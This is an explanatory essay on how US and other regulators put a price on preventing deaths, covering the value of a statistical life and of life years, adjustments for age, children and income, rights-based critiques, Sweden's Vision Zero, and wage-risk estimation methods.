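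Viscusi thought many of the budget office's criticisms of OSHA's analysis were right. But he found that even under all of the budget office's assumptions, the labelling rule's benefits exceeded its costs once he replaced the cost of death with a VSL. His estimate at the time was $3 million, about ten times OSHA's figure. A hypothetical rule that costs $100 million a year and prevents 50 deaths would have benefits of $15 million at $300,000 per death and $150 million at $3 million, so it would pass only at the higher value. The Reagan administration approved the labelling rule.

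An agency that doesn't state its price for a life can end up using inconsistent ones. OSHA's officials had refused to price life but ended up valuing a death at roughly $300,000, even though their own arsenic standard was costing $20.2 million for each cancer death it averted.

The story comes largely from Viscusi, who supplied the $3 million figure that prevailed. He also suspects that other agencies later adopted the VSL partly because multiplying their benefits by ten made their rules more attractive. The episode therefore also partly supports Batkins, because an agency that wants to regulate has a motive to prefer a high price. The approval of one rule doesn't establish that $3 million was correct.

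### More lives for the same money

Suppose a highway authority has two safety programmes. Rumble strips cost $2 million per death prevented, and strengthening bridges costs $20 million. The authority spends $40 million a year on each, so the strips prevent 20 deaths and the bridge work prevents two. If it moves $20 million from bridges to strips, the bridge work prevents one fewer death and the strips prevent ten more, so the total number of deaths prevented rises from 22 to 31 without any extra spending.

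The gains shrink as the money moves, because the authority puts strips on the most dangerous roads first. The next stretch might cost $5 million per death prevented and the one after that $10 million. The authority should stop moving money when preventing one more death costs the same in both programmes. It can reach that point by setting a common price. If both managers fund everything that costs less than $10 million per death prevented and nothing that costs more, moving money between them can't save any more lives.

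A single price is useful even if it is wrong. If it is too low, the authority will spend too little on safety, but it will still prevent as many deaths as that amount of money can.

Tammy Tengs and her colleagues at the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis collected evidence of how far the United States was from this ideal. *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (1995) compares 587 measures, from vaccinations to controls on toxic chemicals, by their net cost per year of life saved. Some of the measures saved more money than they cost, while the most expensive cost $99 billion per year of life. In a later report for the think tank NCPA, Tengs gave these examples:

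| Measure | Cost per year of life saved |
|---|---|
| Sickle-cell screening for black newborns | $236 |
| Heart transplants | $158,000 |
| Seat belts on school buses | $2.8 million |
| Radioactive emission controls at phosphorus plants | $5.4 million |

A fifth of black newborns were not being screened, while the phosphorus controls were fully in force. Tengs calculated that shifting $45,000 a year from those controls would pay to screen the remaining babies and add a total of 192 years to their lives.

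In a 1996 follow-up study, Tengs and her supervisor, John Graham, took the 185 measures for which they had national figures and asked experts how widely each was used. The measures cost $21.4 billion a year and saved 592,000 years of life. Spending the same money on the most cost-effective measures would have saved 1,230,000. Tengs and Graham put the difference at about 60,000 lives a year. They found no relationship between how cost-effective a measure was and whether anyone had adopted it.

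### The dispute over the 60,000 lives

Graham called this loss "statistical murder" when he testified to Congress, and he used the figure to argue for reforming federal regulation. In 2001 President Bush nominated him to run the White House's regulatory review office. In *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform* (2002), the law professor Lisa Heinzerling argued that the study didn't support the charge.

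Her most damaging point was that the study counted money nobody was spending. Of the 185 measures, 90 were environmental controls, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had never put 79 of those into effect. Yet Tengs had told a Senate committee that the study treated only 20 of the 185 measures as entirely unused. At least 59 controls that the agency never imposed must therefore have been counted as existing spending, even though they freed no money for alternatives such as vaccinations.

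Tengs told the committee that, according to experts she had interviewed, some companies might have adopted such controls anyway. Heinzerling thought it very unlikely that firms would voluntarily spend millions of dollars per life saved. Neither Tengs nor Graham answered her request for the rates they had assumed, so she couldn't say how much of the 60,000 was an illusion. According to the NCPA report, all 139 government regulations in the study cost $4.11 billion a year combined, so if the environmental controls were among these, the money never actually spent was at most about a fifth of the study's total spending.

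Heinzerling also found that the study listed some measures more than once, including the phosphorus-plant controls, which appeared five times. She objected that the study ignored non-fatal illness and damage to ecosystems, which are much of the reason for controlling pollution.

Heinzerling also objected to discounting, which counts a benefit for less the later it arrives. Tengs and Graham used a rate of 5% a year. If a measure saves a 35-year-old who would then live to 77, the last of those 42 extra years counts as about an eighth of a year. Heinzerling noted that at this rate, a billion deaths 500 years from now count for less than one death today.

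Tengs argued that without discounting an agency would never spend anything. If saving a life costs $1 million now or later, and money invested at 5% doubles in about 14 years, the agency could save two lives by waiting 14 years or four by waiting 28, and could always save more by waiting longer. Heinzerling replied that saving lives may become more expensive, that postponing pollution controls means losing the people they would have protected, and that no real official behaves this way. The law professor John Donohue had already answered an earlier article of hers on the subject, in *Why we should discount the views of those who discount discounting*.

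Tengs (2002), in *A Response to Lisa Heinzerling's Article*, maintained that moving money to more cost-effective measures would save more lives. She also argued that medical and safety measures have uncounted benefits too, so the study was not necessarily biased against environmental ones. Heinzerling (2002), in *Reply to Dr. Tengs' Response*, agreed that they have such benefits but pointed out that a helmet law does not help an ecosystem.

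Heinzerling was right to reject the charge of murder by regulation. More than half of the potential gain was in medicine, and less than 2% came from rearranging the EPA's own spending. Tengs herself protested that the papers were not about the EPA. Advising pregnant women to stop smoking was one of the most cost-effective measures on the list, but a single price for all regulators would do little to make more doctors give that advice.

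The wide spread in costs is better supported than the 60,000 figure. Morrall (2003), in *Saving Lives*, compared 76 actions that the federal government actually issued between 1967 and 2001, and still found wide differences in cost-effectiveness. Rules on safety and heart disease were more cost-effective than rules on cancer. Spending more evenly would have saved more lives, though nobody has a reliable count of how many.

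### One average for everybody

Some people value safety more than others. When Viscusi's average for American workers was about $9 million, workers in dangerous jobs had values far below that, and some in safer jobs had values of $20 million or more. Agencies still generally use one national average.

When a risk falls on everyone equally, the average VSL gives the right total. Suppose 50,000 people in a city have a VSL of $5 million and another 50,000 have a VSL of $15 million. A road scheme that cuts everyone's risk by 1 in 100,000 prevents one death. The first group would pay $50 each and the second $150 each, for a total of $10 million. An official who knew only the average VSL, $10 million, would get the same total.

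There is also a political reason to use one value for everyone. The EPA once tried a lower value for people over 65 and abandoned it after a public outcry.

As Andersson and Treich warned, the average misleads when a scheme protects one group more than another. If the same city improves a road that only the first group uses and recovers the cost through tolls, it could charge those drivers $80 each for a cut in risk that they value at $50. By Sunstein's reasoning they are worse off, and he has argued that the price should vary more than it does. An agency that keeps to the average in such a case has gone beyond the preferences of the people at risk and decided that everyone's safety should count equally. That may well be the right decision, but Schelling's argument doesn't justify it.

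## The case for prices that vary with age, income or need

Some people accept that regulators must price deaths but don't think they should use one average price for everyone. An American newborn can expect about 77 more years of life and an 85-year-old about six, yet an agency that uses the average gives both deaths the same value. A surgeon will also usually pay more than a cleaner for the same reduction in risk, and the average doesn't show this difference. Most of the adjustments American officials have made for these differences did not last.

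### Counting years instead of lives

The value of a statistical life year (VSLY) is what people will pay for one more expected year of life. Kniesner and Viscusi (2024), in *A Tale of the Tails*, treat the VSL as the total value of all the years a person can still expect, with later years discounted. If L is the number of years left and r is the discount rate,

VSLY = r × VSL / (1 − (1 + r)^(−L))

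A 40-year-old American can expect to live about 39 more years. With a VSL of $12 million and a discount rate of 3%, the value of a statistical life year (VSLY) is about $526,000. The VSLY depends heavily on the discount rate, falling to $308,000 with no discounting and rising to $1.23 million at 10%.

Ranking safety measures by years of life saved instead of deaths prevented can reverse a choice between them. Suppose two measures cost $50 million each. Cleaner air would prevent ten deaths among people with 10 years left, and a campaign against speeding would prevent four deaths among young drivers with 60 years left. Discounted at 3%, the 10 years count as 8.5 and the 60 years as 27.7.

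| | Cleaner air | Speeding campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths prevented | 10 | 4 |
| Years of life saved | 100 | 240 |
| Benefit at $12 million a life | $120 million | $48 million |
| Benefit at $526,000 a discounted year | $45 million | $58 million |

With a price per life, only the cleaner air is worth its cost. With a price per year, only the speeding campaign is.

If every agency valued years of life instead of deaths, little would change for transport regulators, because road crashes kill many young people. Environmental rules would become much harder to justify. Kniesner and Viscusi report that the cost of these rules per death prevented would more than double after adjusting for the years of life at stake. People who die of cancer, for example, lose on average less than 40% as many years as people killed in car crashes.

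The VSLY has the advantage of counting how much life a measure saves, but people's willingness to pay doesn't simply follow the number of years they have left. In the wage data that Kniesner and Viscusi use, the VSL rises from $6.1 million at age 18 to $14.3 million at 46, then falls to $9.4 million at 62, much as incomes do. The value of a single year peaks at 54, so multiplying one average VSLY by the years remaining values older workers' lives below what their own willingness to pay implies. Kniesner and Viscusi would keep a single VSL for most rules and use the VSLY for very short extensions of life, such as when a drug gives dying patients a few more months.

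Viscusi has since produced higher estimates. *Viscusi on The Value of a Statistical Life Year* (Solum 2026) reproduces his abstract, which gives a range of $600,000 to $800,000 per year of life at a 3% discount rate. Viscusi both divided up a VSL, as above, and estimated the value of a year directly from labour market data, and the direct method gave the larger figures. If the range held at every age, preventing the death of a 40-year-old would be worth $13.7 million to $18.2 million, which is consistent with the Department of Transportation's $14.2 million. Preventing the death of a 75-year-old with 11.6 years left would be worth $5.8 million to $7.7 million. Even with a generous price per year, preventing the older person's death is worth less than half as much, which makes the method politically difficult.

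### The senior discount

The EPA valued deaths in two ways when it analyzed Clear Skies, the Bush administration's plan to reduce pollution from power plants. About three-quarters of the deaths the plan would have prevented were among people over 65. The EPA's main estimate valued every death at $6.1 million. Its alternative estimate started from $3.7 million for younger people and $2.3 million, or 37% less, for those over 70.

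The Center for Effective Government's *Graham Advises Agencies on Valuing Lives of Seniors* traces the EPA's cut in the value of older people's lives to Michael Jones-Lee's 1982 British survey, which transport officials there argued over for years. A later study by Jones-Lee implied a cut of only 8%. The EPA knew of both results and chose the larger cut "to show the maximum impact of the age adjustment."

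In the 2002 version of the analysis, the agency's economists converted the $2.3 million and $3.7 million into values per year of life, because they assumed that pollution took five years from most of its victims, whatever their age. They spread the older group's $2.3 million over 10 remaining years and the younger group's $3.7 million over 35, which made a year worth $258,000 to the older group and $163,000 to the younger. Losing five years then came to $1.25 million for a 70-year-old and $0.79 million for a 40-year-old. The economists therefore valued the older person's death more highly, despite the "senior discount", though both values were a small fraction of $6.1 million.

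Critics attacked the 37% cut, which some called the "senior death discount." The head of the EPA, Christine Todd Whitman, announced on 7 May 2003 that the agency would stop using it, according to *Administration Policy Shows No Respect For Seniors*, a statement published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. On 30 May, John Graham, by then in charge of the White House's regulatory review office, told other agencies to do the same. Congress then banned spending on any economic analysis that used such an adjustment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *How Agencies Monetize “Statistical Lives” Expected to Be Saved By Regulations* (2010). The protesters objected to valuing older people less at all, but the evidence alone was reason enough to drop the 37% figure.

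In September 2003 the White House issued Circular A-4, its guidance to agencies on cost-benefit analysis. It forbids adjusting the VSL for age, but encourages agencies to consider also showing results in life years, with a larger value per statistical life year (VSLY) for older people. This may not satisfy the critics, because older people's lives can still be valued at less in total. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of an agency that values a year at $400,000 for people with 15 years left and $200,000 for people with 40 years left. Without discounting, each life in the older group is valued at $6 million and each life in the younger group at $8 million.

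Two decades later the EPA went back to counting years of life when it estimated the damage from greenhouse gases. Its method divides the VSL by remaining years without discounting. Kniesner and Viscusi calculate that this implies a value of $18.6 million at age 20, $7.2 million at 60 and $2.8 million at 80. The estimate from wage data is about $10.6 million at 60.

### Twice as much for a child

The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) regulates products such as cots, magnets and window blinds, and many of the deaths it tries to prevent are children's. In April 2024, CPSC's *Notice of Availability of Final Guidance for Estimating Value per Statistical Life* set the VSL at $13 million for adults and $26 million for children. A rule that prevented ten children's deaths a year at a cost of $200 million a year would pass a cost-benefit test at the child value but not at the adult value.

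Children don't earn wages or control much money, so the commission relied on surveys that asked parents what they would pay. Five publications put the value of protecting a child at between 1.2 and 2.9 times the value of protecting an adult, and the commission took the rough midpoint. Five of the eight people and groups who commented on the draft wanted some separate value for children. In *New CPSC Guidance Will Double the Value*, Commissioner Trumka expected every other agency that makes rules to save children's lives to follow.

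The surveys were a weak basis for doubling. In one, French parents valued a cut in their child's risk at 2.6 times the same cut in their own. But Kniesner and Viscusi point out that they also valued a cut for other adults in the household at 2.5 times their own. The parents may have been reluctant to put themselves first, rather than especially protective of children. Doubling also meant that the value of protecting someone would halve on their eighteenth birthday. Lisa Robinson, a Harvard researcher who co-wrote the reviews on which the commission relied, told the commission that the ratio was uncertain and the abrupt drop unrealistic.

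The commission withdrew the guidance on 24 February 2026, under the Trump administration, and returned to one value for all ages. In the Federal Register (2026), it cited the limited evidence, the abrupt change in value at the age cutoff, the conflict with other agencies' practice and the risk that courts would strike down rules that used the doubled value. It also objected to "placing a thumb on the benefit-cost scale" to favour a preferred policy.

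The complaint about evidence is sound. The suspicion about motives is harder to assess, because an agency that sincerely valued children more would also make its rules look better by doing so. For a 2022 rule on window-blind cords, according to Kniesner and Viscusi, the benefits would have exceeded the costs only if the commission had tripled the value rather than doubled it. The commission issued the rule anyway, and a federal appeals court overturned it in 2023.

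The commission can still give children priority without putting a different price on their lives. Congress has exempted some of its rules from cost-benefit analysis, including some on children's products, and the commission can choose to work on the hazards that kill children. This keeps the moral judgement out of the price, where it would be hard to see, but doesn't show how much more to spend on a child's safety.

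### Richer people pay more

Willingness to pay rises with income, as the formula for the VSL implies. Agencies raise the VSL as the whole country gets richer, but they don't vary it between richer and poorer groups. Adler, Hammitt and Treich (2013), in *The Social Value of Mortality Risk Reduction*, mention that officials rejected a higher VSL for airline passengers, who are relatively well-off, even though the passengers would have paid for the regulation and benefited from it.

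Sunstein's reasoning supports using individual values in such cases, so that in principle each person would have her own price for each risk. Suppose it costs $8 million per death prevented to make a street safer, and the residents pay. With a uniform price of $10 million, the regulator would require the work both on a street where the average VSL is $4 million and on one where it is $16 million. With individual values, the poorer residents of the first street would not have to pay twice what the safety improvement is worth to them.

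The result looks very different if the money comes from general taxation. Under individual values, the workmen would still go only to the richer street, and the poorer residents would help pay for it. Those residents would have gained from the same work on their own street, since other taxpayers would have covered most of the cost. A regulator often can't tell which case it faces, because it doesn't know how much of a rule's cost will end up in prices, wages or profits.

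### Weighting money by what it is worth to people

An analyst can deal with the problem directly by multiplying each person's gains and losses by a distributional weight, which is larger for the poor because an extra pound does more for them. In the social welfare approach that Adler and colleagues examine, the analyst goes further and ranks policies by people's well-being, treating money only as a means to it.

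The woman in the earlier example has £500,000 and a VSL of £2 million. A neighbour with the same preferences has £8 million, 16 times as much, so his VSL is £32 million. But utility in that example is the fourth root of wealth, so his utility is only twice hers, and an extra pound adds one-eighth as much to his utility as to hers.

A council can afford only one of two schemes. The first would prevent three deaths among poorer people, valued at £2 million each, and the second would prevent one death among rich people, valued at £32 million. Without weights, the council compares £6 million with £32 million and chooses the second scheme. If it multiplies the £32 million by one-eighth, it compares £6 million with £4 million and chooses the first.

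These weights give the utilitarian answer, which adds up everyone's well-being equally. Preventing the rich man's death still counts twice as much as preventing hers, because he enjoys life more on this scale. Prioritarians, who give more weight to gains for people who are worse off, would narrow the gap. If the council added up the square roots of people's expected utilities, his death would count 1.4 times as much as hers. If it added up the logarithms, the two deaths would count the same, as long as both people faced the same risk. Under either rule, somebody in greater danger counts slightly more, so the method can take account of need as well as poverty.

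Weights apply to costs too. Suppose the scheme that prevents three deaths costs £7 million. If people like the woman pay for it, the weight is the same on both sides and the scheme fails, with £6 million of benefits against £7 million of costs, as Sunstein would want. If people like her neighbour pay, the weighted cost is only £875,000 and the scheme passes. An agency that uses one average VSL but leaves costs unweighted treats the deaths alike but ignores how heavily the cost burdens the people who pay it.

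The drawback is that somebody has to choose the weights. If the council had judged a pound to be worth a quarter as much to the rich man, instead of an eighth, his scheme would have come to £8 million and won. Many American economists prefer to avoid that choice by asking whether the winners from a policy could compensate the losers and still be better off, even if no compensation is paid. Adler and colleagues describe this as the dominant view in the United States, while the social welfare approach has had more influence in Britain and the rest of Europe.

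### The rise and fall of official weights

For a short time, American agencies had the White House's approval to use weights. The 2003 version of Circular A-4 had not offered them, but the Biden administration added the option in a new version, issued on 9 November 2023 and applied to proposed rules from March 2024. *Improving Distributional Analysis in Regulatory Evaluation* (2025) describes these weights, which reflect how much an extra dollar is worth at different incomes, and warns of problems with modelling and data. To use them, an agency must know the incomes of the people who gain and of those who pay. Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit-cost analysis is practical and effective* is more optimistic and argues that many federal agencies could use such weights.

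They had little time to try, because the Trump administration rescinded the new circular in February 2025 and, as Dudley recounts, went back to the 2003 version. Circular A-94, a companion document for federal spending, had a similar revision in 2023, and Robinson noted with some surprise that the White House had not rescinded it when she wrote about the change. The 2003 rules now cover more regulators than they used to. In 2024 the CPSC still considered itself exempt from them as an independent agency, but in its 2026 Federal Register notice it accepted that a 2025 executive order had brought it under White House guidance.

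## The case against pricing deaths

Some critics reject any price for a death, whether a single average or one that varies with age and income. They argue that a victim nobody can identify in advance is still a victim, that people have a right not to be killed, that many people never agreed to the risks they bear, or that money misrepresents what a life is worth. Sweden has based its road policy on a similar refusal since 1997, although its planners still put a money value on deaths.

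### Victims nobody can name

The puzzle about learning who bears a risk comes from Broome's *Trying to Value a Life* (1978), which criticizes the compensation test. A project passes this test if its winners could compensate its losers and still be better off. Each loser names the smallest payment that would make up for the loss, so if the winners pay, nobody ends up worse off.

Now suppose the project will immediately kill someone who has nobody to leave money to. Money would be useless to the victim, so the loss is infinite, and any project that kills someone fails the test. Broome thought it absurd to reject such projects automatically, since one of them might spare millions of people great suffering.

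The economist E. J. Mishan, like Schelling, avoided pricing a known person's death by pricing the small risk that each person faces before anyone knows who will die. Broome objected that this works only because the victim doesn't yet know that they will die. In one example, a government considers closing the only treatment centre for a rare and otherwise fatal disease while people are waiting for their test results. Suppose closing it would save £5 million, and one of the 10,000 people waiting has the disease. If each would accept £200 to bear a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, compensation comes to £2 million, which is less than the saving, so the closure passes. The next day the results arrive, and the same closure fails because no sum is enough to compensate the one patient.

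Broome's other examples show the trick more clearly. The government might already have the results but withhold them from the patients so that it could pay less compensation. It might prefer a project that kills a thousand unknown people to one that kills a single known person. If people ignore risks as small as one in ten million, a country of 50 million could kill five of them at random and count the cost as zero. In every case the government knows that somebody will die and that this person, whoever it is, would not accept any sum of money in exchange for their life.

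Passing the test shows that a project could leave nobody worse off, but Broome accepted that a project that harms some people may still be worth doing. He compared money with roses. No number of roses would compensate somebody for a major loss, which shows only that roses are a poor measure of large losses. Money can measure more than roses can, but he thought it couldn't measure a death.

Economists have a good answer in Hammitt and Treich's two-person example, which shows that the error lies in the valuation made after people learn who is in danger. Before they learn this, they are all alike, so the sum of their compensation correctly measures the effect on total well-being. Learning the names can even do harm if it leads an agency that adds up compensation to reject a project that would have raised total well-being.

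Linnerooth (1982), in *Murdering Statistical Lives...?*, defends valuing risks before anyone knows who will die, but only when each person's risk is small, as it is under most road safety rules. This defence preserves the calculation for those rules but gives up the claim Broome attacked, that compensation leaves nobody worse off. Total well-being then has to justify the price, and that will not persuade anyone who thinks the state may not trade one person's life for other people's convenience.

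Broome himself doesn't object to valuing lives. In his lecture *How to value a person's life* (2022), he argued that a 1 in 10,000 risk of death is exactly 1/10,000 as bad as death. He hates the word "statistical" because it suggests that unnamed deaths matter less. A new railway also saves time for passengers nobody can name, he points out in *The Value of Life in the Social Cost of Carbon* (2024), but people don't usually speak of the value of a statistical hour. He would measure the value of lives in healthy years and adjust sums of money for what they are worth to different people.

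### A right not to be killed

A person who would gain $10 million from a neighbour's death may not shoot the neighbour on the grounds that the official value of a life is lower. In *The Rights of Statistical People*, Heinzerling (2000) asks why a company may cause deaths by the same reasoning. In her view, a regulator who rejects a safety rule because it costs too much per death prevented is allowing one person to kill another whenever avoiding the death would be expensive.

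Heinzerling doesn't think it matters that the victims are unknown. When somebody put cyanide in Tylenol capsules in 1982, the public response was no weaker because nobody knew which capsules were poisoned or who would swallow them. City dwellers, meanwhile, regularly walk past homeless people they can plainly see. Heinzerling suspects that people help those they can identify with, which is a poor basis for a right. She also argues that scientific uncertainty doesn't justify a price. If scientists doubt that a chemical kills anyone, an agency should adjust its estimate of the number of deaths.

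Agencies usually reply that they are valuing risks, not lives. Heinzerling argues that they should then add something for the deaths themselves, which they never do. The economist James Broughel, in *Rethinking the Value of Life*, calls the distinction "semantics", because an agency that expects a rule to save two people multiplies the VSL by two. Broome agrees that nobody can value a risk of death without implying a value for the death. Broughel and Heinzerling both reject the agencies' reply, though Broughel wants to value people by their financial contributions and Heinzerling wants no price at all. The Department of Transportation's $14.2 million is roughly the most it will make others spend to prevent a death, whatever it calls the figure.

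Heinzerling developed the argument with the economist Frank Ackerman in *Pricing the Priceless* (2002). They argue that nobody can buy the right to kill another person, and that pricing deaths in advance comes close to selling it. Suppose a factory's smoke kills one neighbour a year, and a filter that would prevent the death costs $20 million a year. A regulator that values a death at $14.2 million would not require the filter. A real buyer would at least have to pay, but here the owner keeps the $20 million and the neighbours get nothing. *Philosophical Origins of the Economic Valuation of Life*, by the economist James Robinson (1986), traces this lack of payment to a 1939 version of the compensation test, under which those who gain from a policy need not actually compensate those who lose.

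A strict right against foreseeable injury would forbid too much. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, discusses people who live under flight paths and never fly. Ten million of them each face a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of severe injury from falling aircraft parts. About ten injuries are therefore likely, and the chance that nobody gets hurt is about 1 in 22,000. If each person had such a right, all flights and most driving would have to stop.

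Some philosophers avoid this result by judging a practice on the risk each person faces beforehand. Each person under the flight path bears only a tiny risk, which is a lighter burden than giving up air travel, so none of them can reasonably object. But Broome's comparison between one known victim and a thousand unknown ones is a problem for this view too. On this view, the known victim has a much stronger complaint than any of the others, however many of them will die. The philosopher Tomi Francis objects that judging by prior risk gives implausible priority to identified victims.

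The law also weighs costs before anyone is hurt. American courts often decide negligence cases by asking whether a precaution would have cost less than the harm it was likely to prevent, a test Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. Heinzerling's gunman also intends to kill, and the factory owner doesn't. Her comparison with murder therefore goes too far, but the factory's neighbours still have a complaint that a driver who turned down a safer car lacks.

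### Risks people did not choose

A driver who buys a small car to save fuel takes a risk and keeps the savings, but a pedestrian the car might hit has no say in the purchase and gets none of the savings.

Suppose a city wants to raise a speed limit from 20 to 30 miles an hour. The 50,000 drivers who use the roads would each save time worth $60 a year, or $3 million in total. Another 40,000 people, who walk there but never drive, would each face an extra yearly risk of death of 1 in 200,000. That comes to 0.2 deaths a year, which cost $2.84 million at the current VSL, so the higher limit passes a cost-benefit test. The drivers could pay each pedestrian $71 and still have $160,000 left, but the test doesn't require them to pay anything. If the pedestrians and the drivers were the same people, the time saved would make up for the added risk for most of them. If the pedestrians are children or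 people too old to drive, they bear the risk for other people's benefit.

Imposed risks fall unevenly. Shrader-Frechette (2007) writes that children, minorities, poor people and blue-collar workers suffer most of the deaths from pollution. Economists infer the price of a death from the extra pay that some of those workers get for dangerous jobs. That pay shows consent only if workers know the danger and have other jobs to choose from. A worker who doesn't know that asbestos causes cancer, for example, won't ask for extra pay to handle it. Robinson points out that market prices reflect ignorance and the distribution of income as well as people's wishes.

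Michael Jones-Lee and his colleagues defended willingness to pay by arguing that public decisions should reflect the "interests, preferences and attitudes to risk" of the people they affect. No city can get every pedestrian to agree to a speed limit, but a price based on what pedestrians would want is at least closer to consent than one an official chose for them. The price doesn't settle who should pay, however. A city that used it to set the limit could still tax drivers to build safer crossings.

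Compensating victims afterwards would also help. Endörfer discusses Jeb, an Amish farmer who loses an arm to a piece of falling aircraft. The philosopher Rahul Kumar would permit air travel if airlines take proper care and victims like Jeb can claim compensation. Endörfer replies that someone who judges an activity by its risk beforehand can justify only a payment reduced in proportion to the probability of harm. If losing an arm warrants $1 million, a one-in-a-million risk of losing it warrants $1. He thinks Jeb should get the full amount, and that a duty to compensate is a reasonable compromise between banning risky activities and allowing them freely. Compensation works less well for deaths, because the victim can't receive the money.

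Fairness can also conflict with saving the most years of life. Linnerooth describes a planned power station whose budget covers either scrubbers to clean its smoke or safety improvements for its workers. Each worker faces a greater risk than each resident who breathes the smoke, but there are so many more residents that the smoke would take more years of life in total. Protecting the workers would spread the risk more evenly but save fewer years of life. Consent is a reason to choose the scrubbers, because the workers at least took the job, while the residents never chose to breathe the smoke.

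Britain's National Radiological Protection Board preferred to spread risk. It put a higher cost on the same total dose of radiation when fewer people received it. Broome thinks fairness may support this preference, but not the board's reasoning, which relied on the fact that the compensation people would demand for bearing a risk rises faster than the risk itself. He would count fairness separately from the good a policy does.

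### What money misrepresents

The political scientist Steven Kelman argued in *Cost-Benefit Analysis: An Ethical Critique* (1981) that an act, such as keeping a promise, can be right even when its costs exceed its benefits. He also argued that putting a price on something can lower its value, since people value some things partly because they are not for sale. A friendship, for example, is weaker if one friend can say how much money she would take to betray the other.

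The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson made a related argument in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993). She wrote that people value things in different ways, and that they use goods but owe one another respect. A parent may take a dangerous job because her children need the income, and see the wage as a way to meet an obligation rather than as payment for a higher risk of death. An economist who infers a VSL from her wage will get the same figure whatever her reasons.

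Governments have protested when a price on deaths seemed to be a judgement of people's worth. In 1995 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, published a report suggesting that the value of a statistical life is roughly proportional to a country's income. Broome recounts that a group of poor countries objected to the implication that one American life is worth about 20 Indian lives. The report was meant only to show what people in each country would pay. After months of argument, the panel changed its summary but not the main text. Broome blames the word "value", which can mean either a sum of money or how good something is.

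American officials knew about this danger. A 1993 Department of Transportation memo, which Heinzerling quotes, told staff to call the department's $2.5 million figure a reasonable estimate of what people would pay for safety, and not to write that the department had "set the value of life" at that amount.

The economist Robert Solow replied to Kelman that society needs cost-benefit analysis only when it must give up some of one good thing to get more of another. A road budget always involves such choices, even if regulators refuse to name a price. Refusing to compare costs can also waste money that would have done good elsewhere. Broome cites the British National Health Service, which plans to spend money originally meant for health on cutting its carbon emissions to net zero by 2045, apparently without considering the cost.

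Solow's argument answers Kelman's objection wherever safety competes with other things people need. It does not resolve Anderson's doubt about wages, because a regulator may have to choose a price without good reason to think that workers' pay reveals it.

### Sweden's Vision Zero

In October 1997 the Swedish parliament adopted Vision Zero, a road safety policy with the long-term goal that nobody should die or be seriously injured on the roads. Claes Tingvall, one of its architects, and Narelle Haworth wrote in *Vision Zero* (1999) that, under the policy, society may not trade life and health for other benefits, such as shorter journeys.

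The policy also changes who is responsible for crashes. Drivers must still obey the rules, but the people who design roads and vehicles must make sure that ordinary mistakes don't kill anyone. Tingvall and Haworth therefore started from what the human body can survive. They recommended a maximum of 30 kilometres an hour where cars can hit pedestrians, 50 where cars can hit each other from the side and 70 where they can collide head-on. Engineers who want to allow higher speeds must first separate the traffic, for example with a barrier down the middle of the road.

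The hypothetical city would have to keep its limit at 20 miles an hour, already slightly above 30 kilometres an hour, however much time a higher limit would save drivers. This would protect pedestrians who never agreed to the danger, as Heinzerling would want.

But the Swedish Transport Administration still includes a VSL in its guidelines for appraising road and rail projects, and analysts add the value of deaths prevented to the value of travel time saved. Sweden also has many rural roads with no central barrier and a limit of 80 kilometres an hour, which is above Tingvall and Haworth's maximum for roads where cars can collide head-on.

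A planner who turns down a barrier because it costs more than the VSL allows seems to make the trade that Vision Zero forbids. But the Norwegian road safety researcher Rune Elvik warned in 1999 that an all-out effort to eliminate road deaths might increase deaths overall, because its cost would make people poorer, and poorer people die younger.

The Swedish philosophers Rosencrantz, Edvardsson and Hansson defended the policy in *Vision Zero – Is it irrational?* (2007), arguing that a goal can be rational even if nobody can fully reach it, as long as it guides and motivates people. Planners can then use the VSL to decide what to build first, but not when to stop. A barrier that fails this year's appraisal stays on the list, and the deaths on that road remain a problem for the designers to solve. Until the barrier is built, though, people using the road face the same risk of death as they would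 under an ordinary cost-benefit test.

A government could also work backwards from its target to a price. Broome describes this method for climate policy, where planners can set the cost of carbon at whatever level will meet a chosen temperature target. Suppose that barriers would prevent 60 road deaths a year at 20 million kronor per death prevented, and that rebuilding junctions would prevent another 40 at 50 million each. With a VSL of 40 million, planners would build only the barriers. If parliament wanted 90 fewer deaths a year, they would also have to rebuild most of the junctions, which would require a price of at least 50 million. That price would reflect parliament's target and no longer what the people at risk would pay.

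## How well the price can be measured

The price is based on what people would pay for safety, which economists have inferred from wages in dangerous jobs, from what people did when a law or a war changed their risks, and from surveys. In 2019 dollars, the estimates range from about $500,000 to $13 million per death prevented.

### Extra pay for dangerous jobs

Employers usually have to pay more to fill a dangerous job than a safe one that is otherwise similar. In a wage-risk study, researchers collect data on many workers and fit an equation such as

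ln(wage) = a + b × risk + c × other traits + error

Here ln is the natural logarithm, risk is the yearly number of deaths per 100,000 workers in that kind of job, and the other traits include schooling, experience and region. The coefficient b is roughly the proportion by which pay rises when the risk goes up by 1 in 100,000. Suppose b is 0.002 and the average worker earns $60,000 a year. Workers then get an extra $120 a year for the added risk, and dividing $120 by 1/100,000 gives a VSL of $12 million.

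If b were 0.001 instead, the VSL would be $6 million. The two results reflect a pay difference of $60 a year, or a little over a dollar a week, which the researcher has to separate from all the other reasons one person earns more than another.

Thaler and Rosen's early estimate, which the Federal Aviation Administration drew on, was $176,000 in 1967 dollars, or about $1.3 million in 2019 dollars. Viscusi's figure for American workers is now about $10 million. Part of the gap exists because Thaler and Rosen studied unusually dangerous occupations, which attract people who mind danger less.

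Another part may come from errors in the risk figures. Researchers rarely know how dangerous an individual job is, so they give each worker the average death rate for an industry or occupation. A bookkeeper at a mining company may be assigned the same risk as a miner. Random errors pull b towards zero. If half of the variation in the recorded risks is noise, a true VSL of $12 million will come out as $6 million. Errors that aren't random can raise b instead. If well-paid office staff are recorded as doing dangerous work, for example, the equation attributes part of their salaries to danger.

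American researchers now have a much better count of deaths at work, the Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries. The Department of Transportation set its current value by averaging studies that used this census. But a better count doesn't help if workers misjudge the danger.

Dangerous jobs also tend to be dirty, noisy and exhausting, and employers have to pay for that too. If the equation leaves out noise, the extra pay for noise is counted as pay for the risk of death, and the VSL comes out too high. Leaving out ability makes the VSL too low, because capable workers can often get both higher pay and a safer job. Jones-Lee and Spackman add that union pressure may set some wages, in which case the extra pay doesn't show what individual workers would accept.

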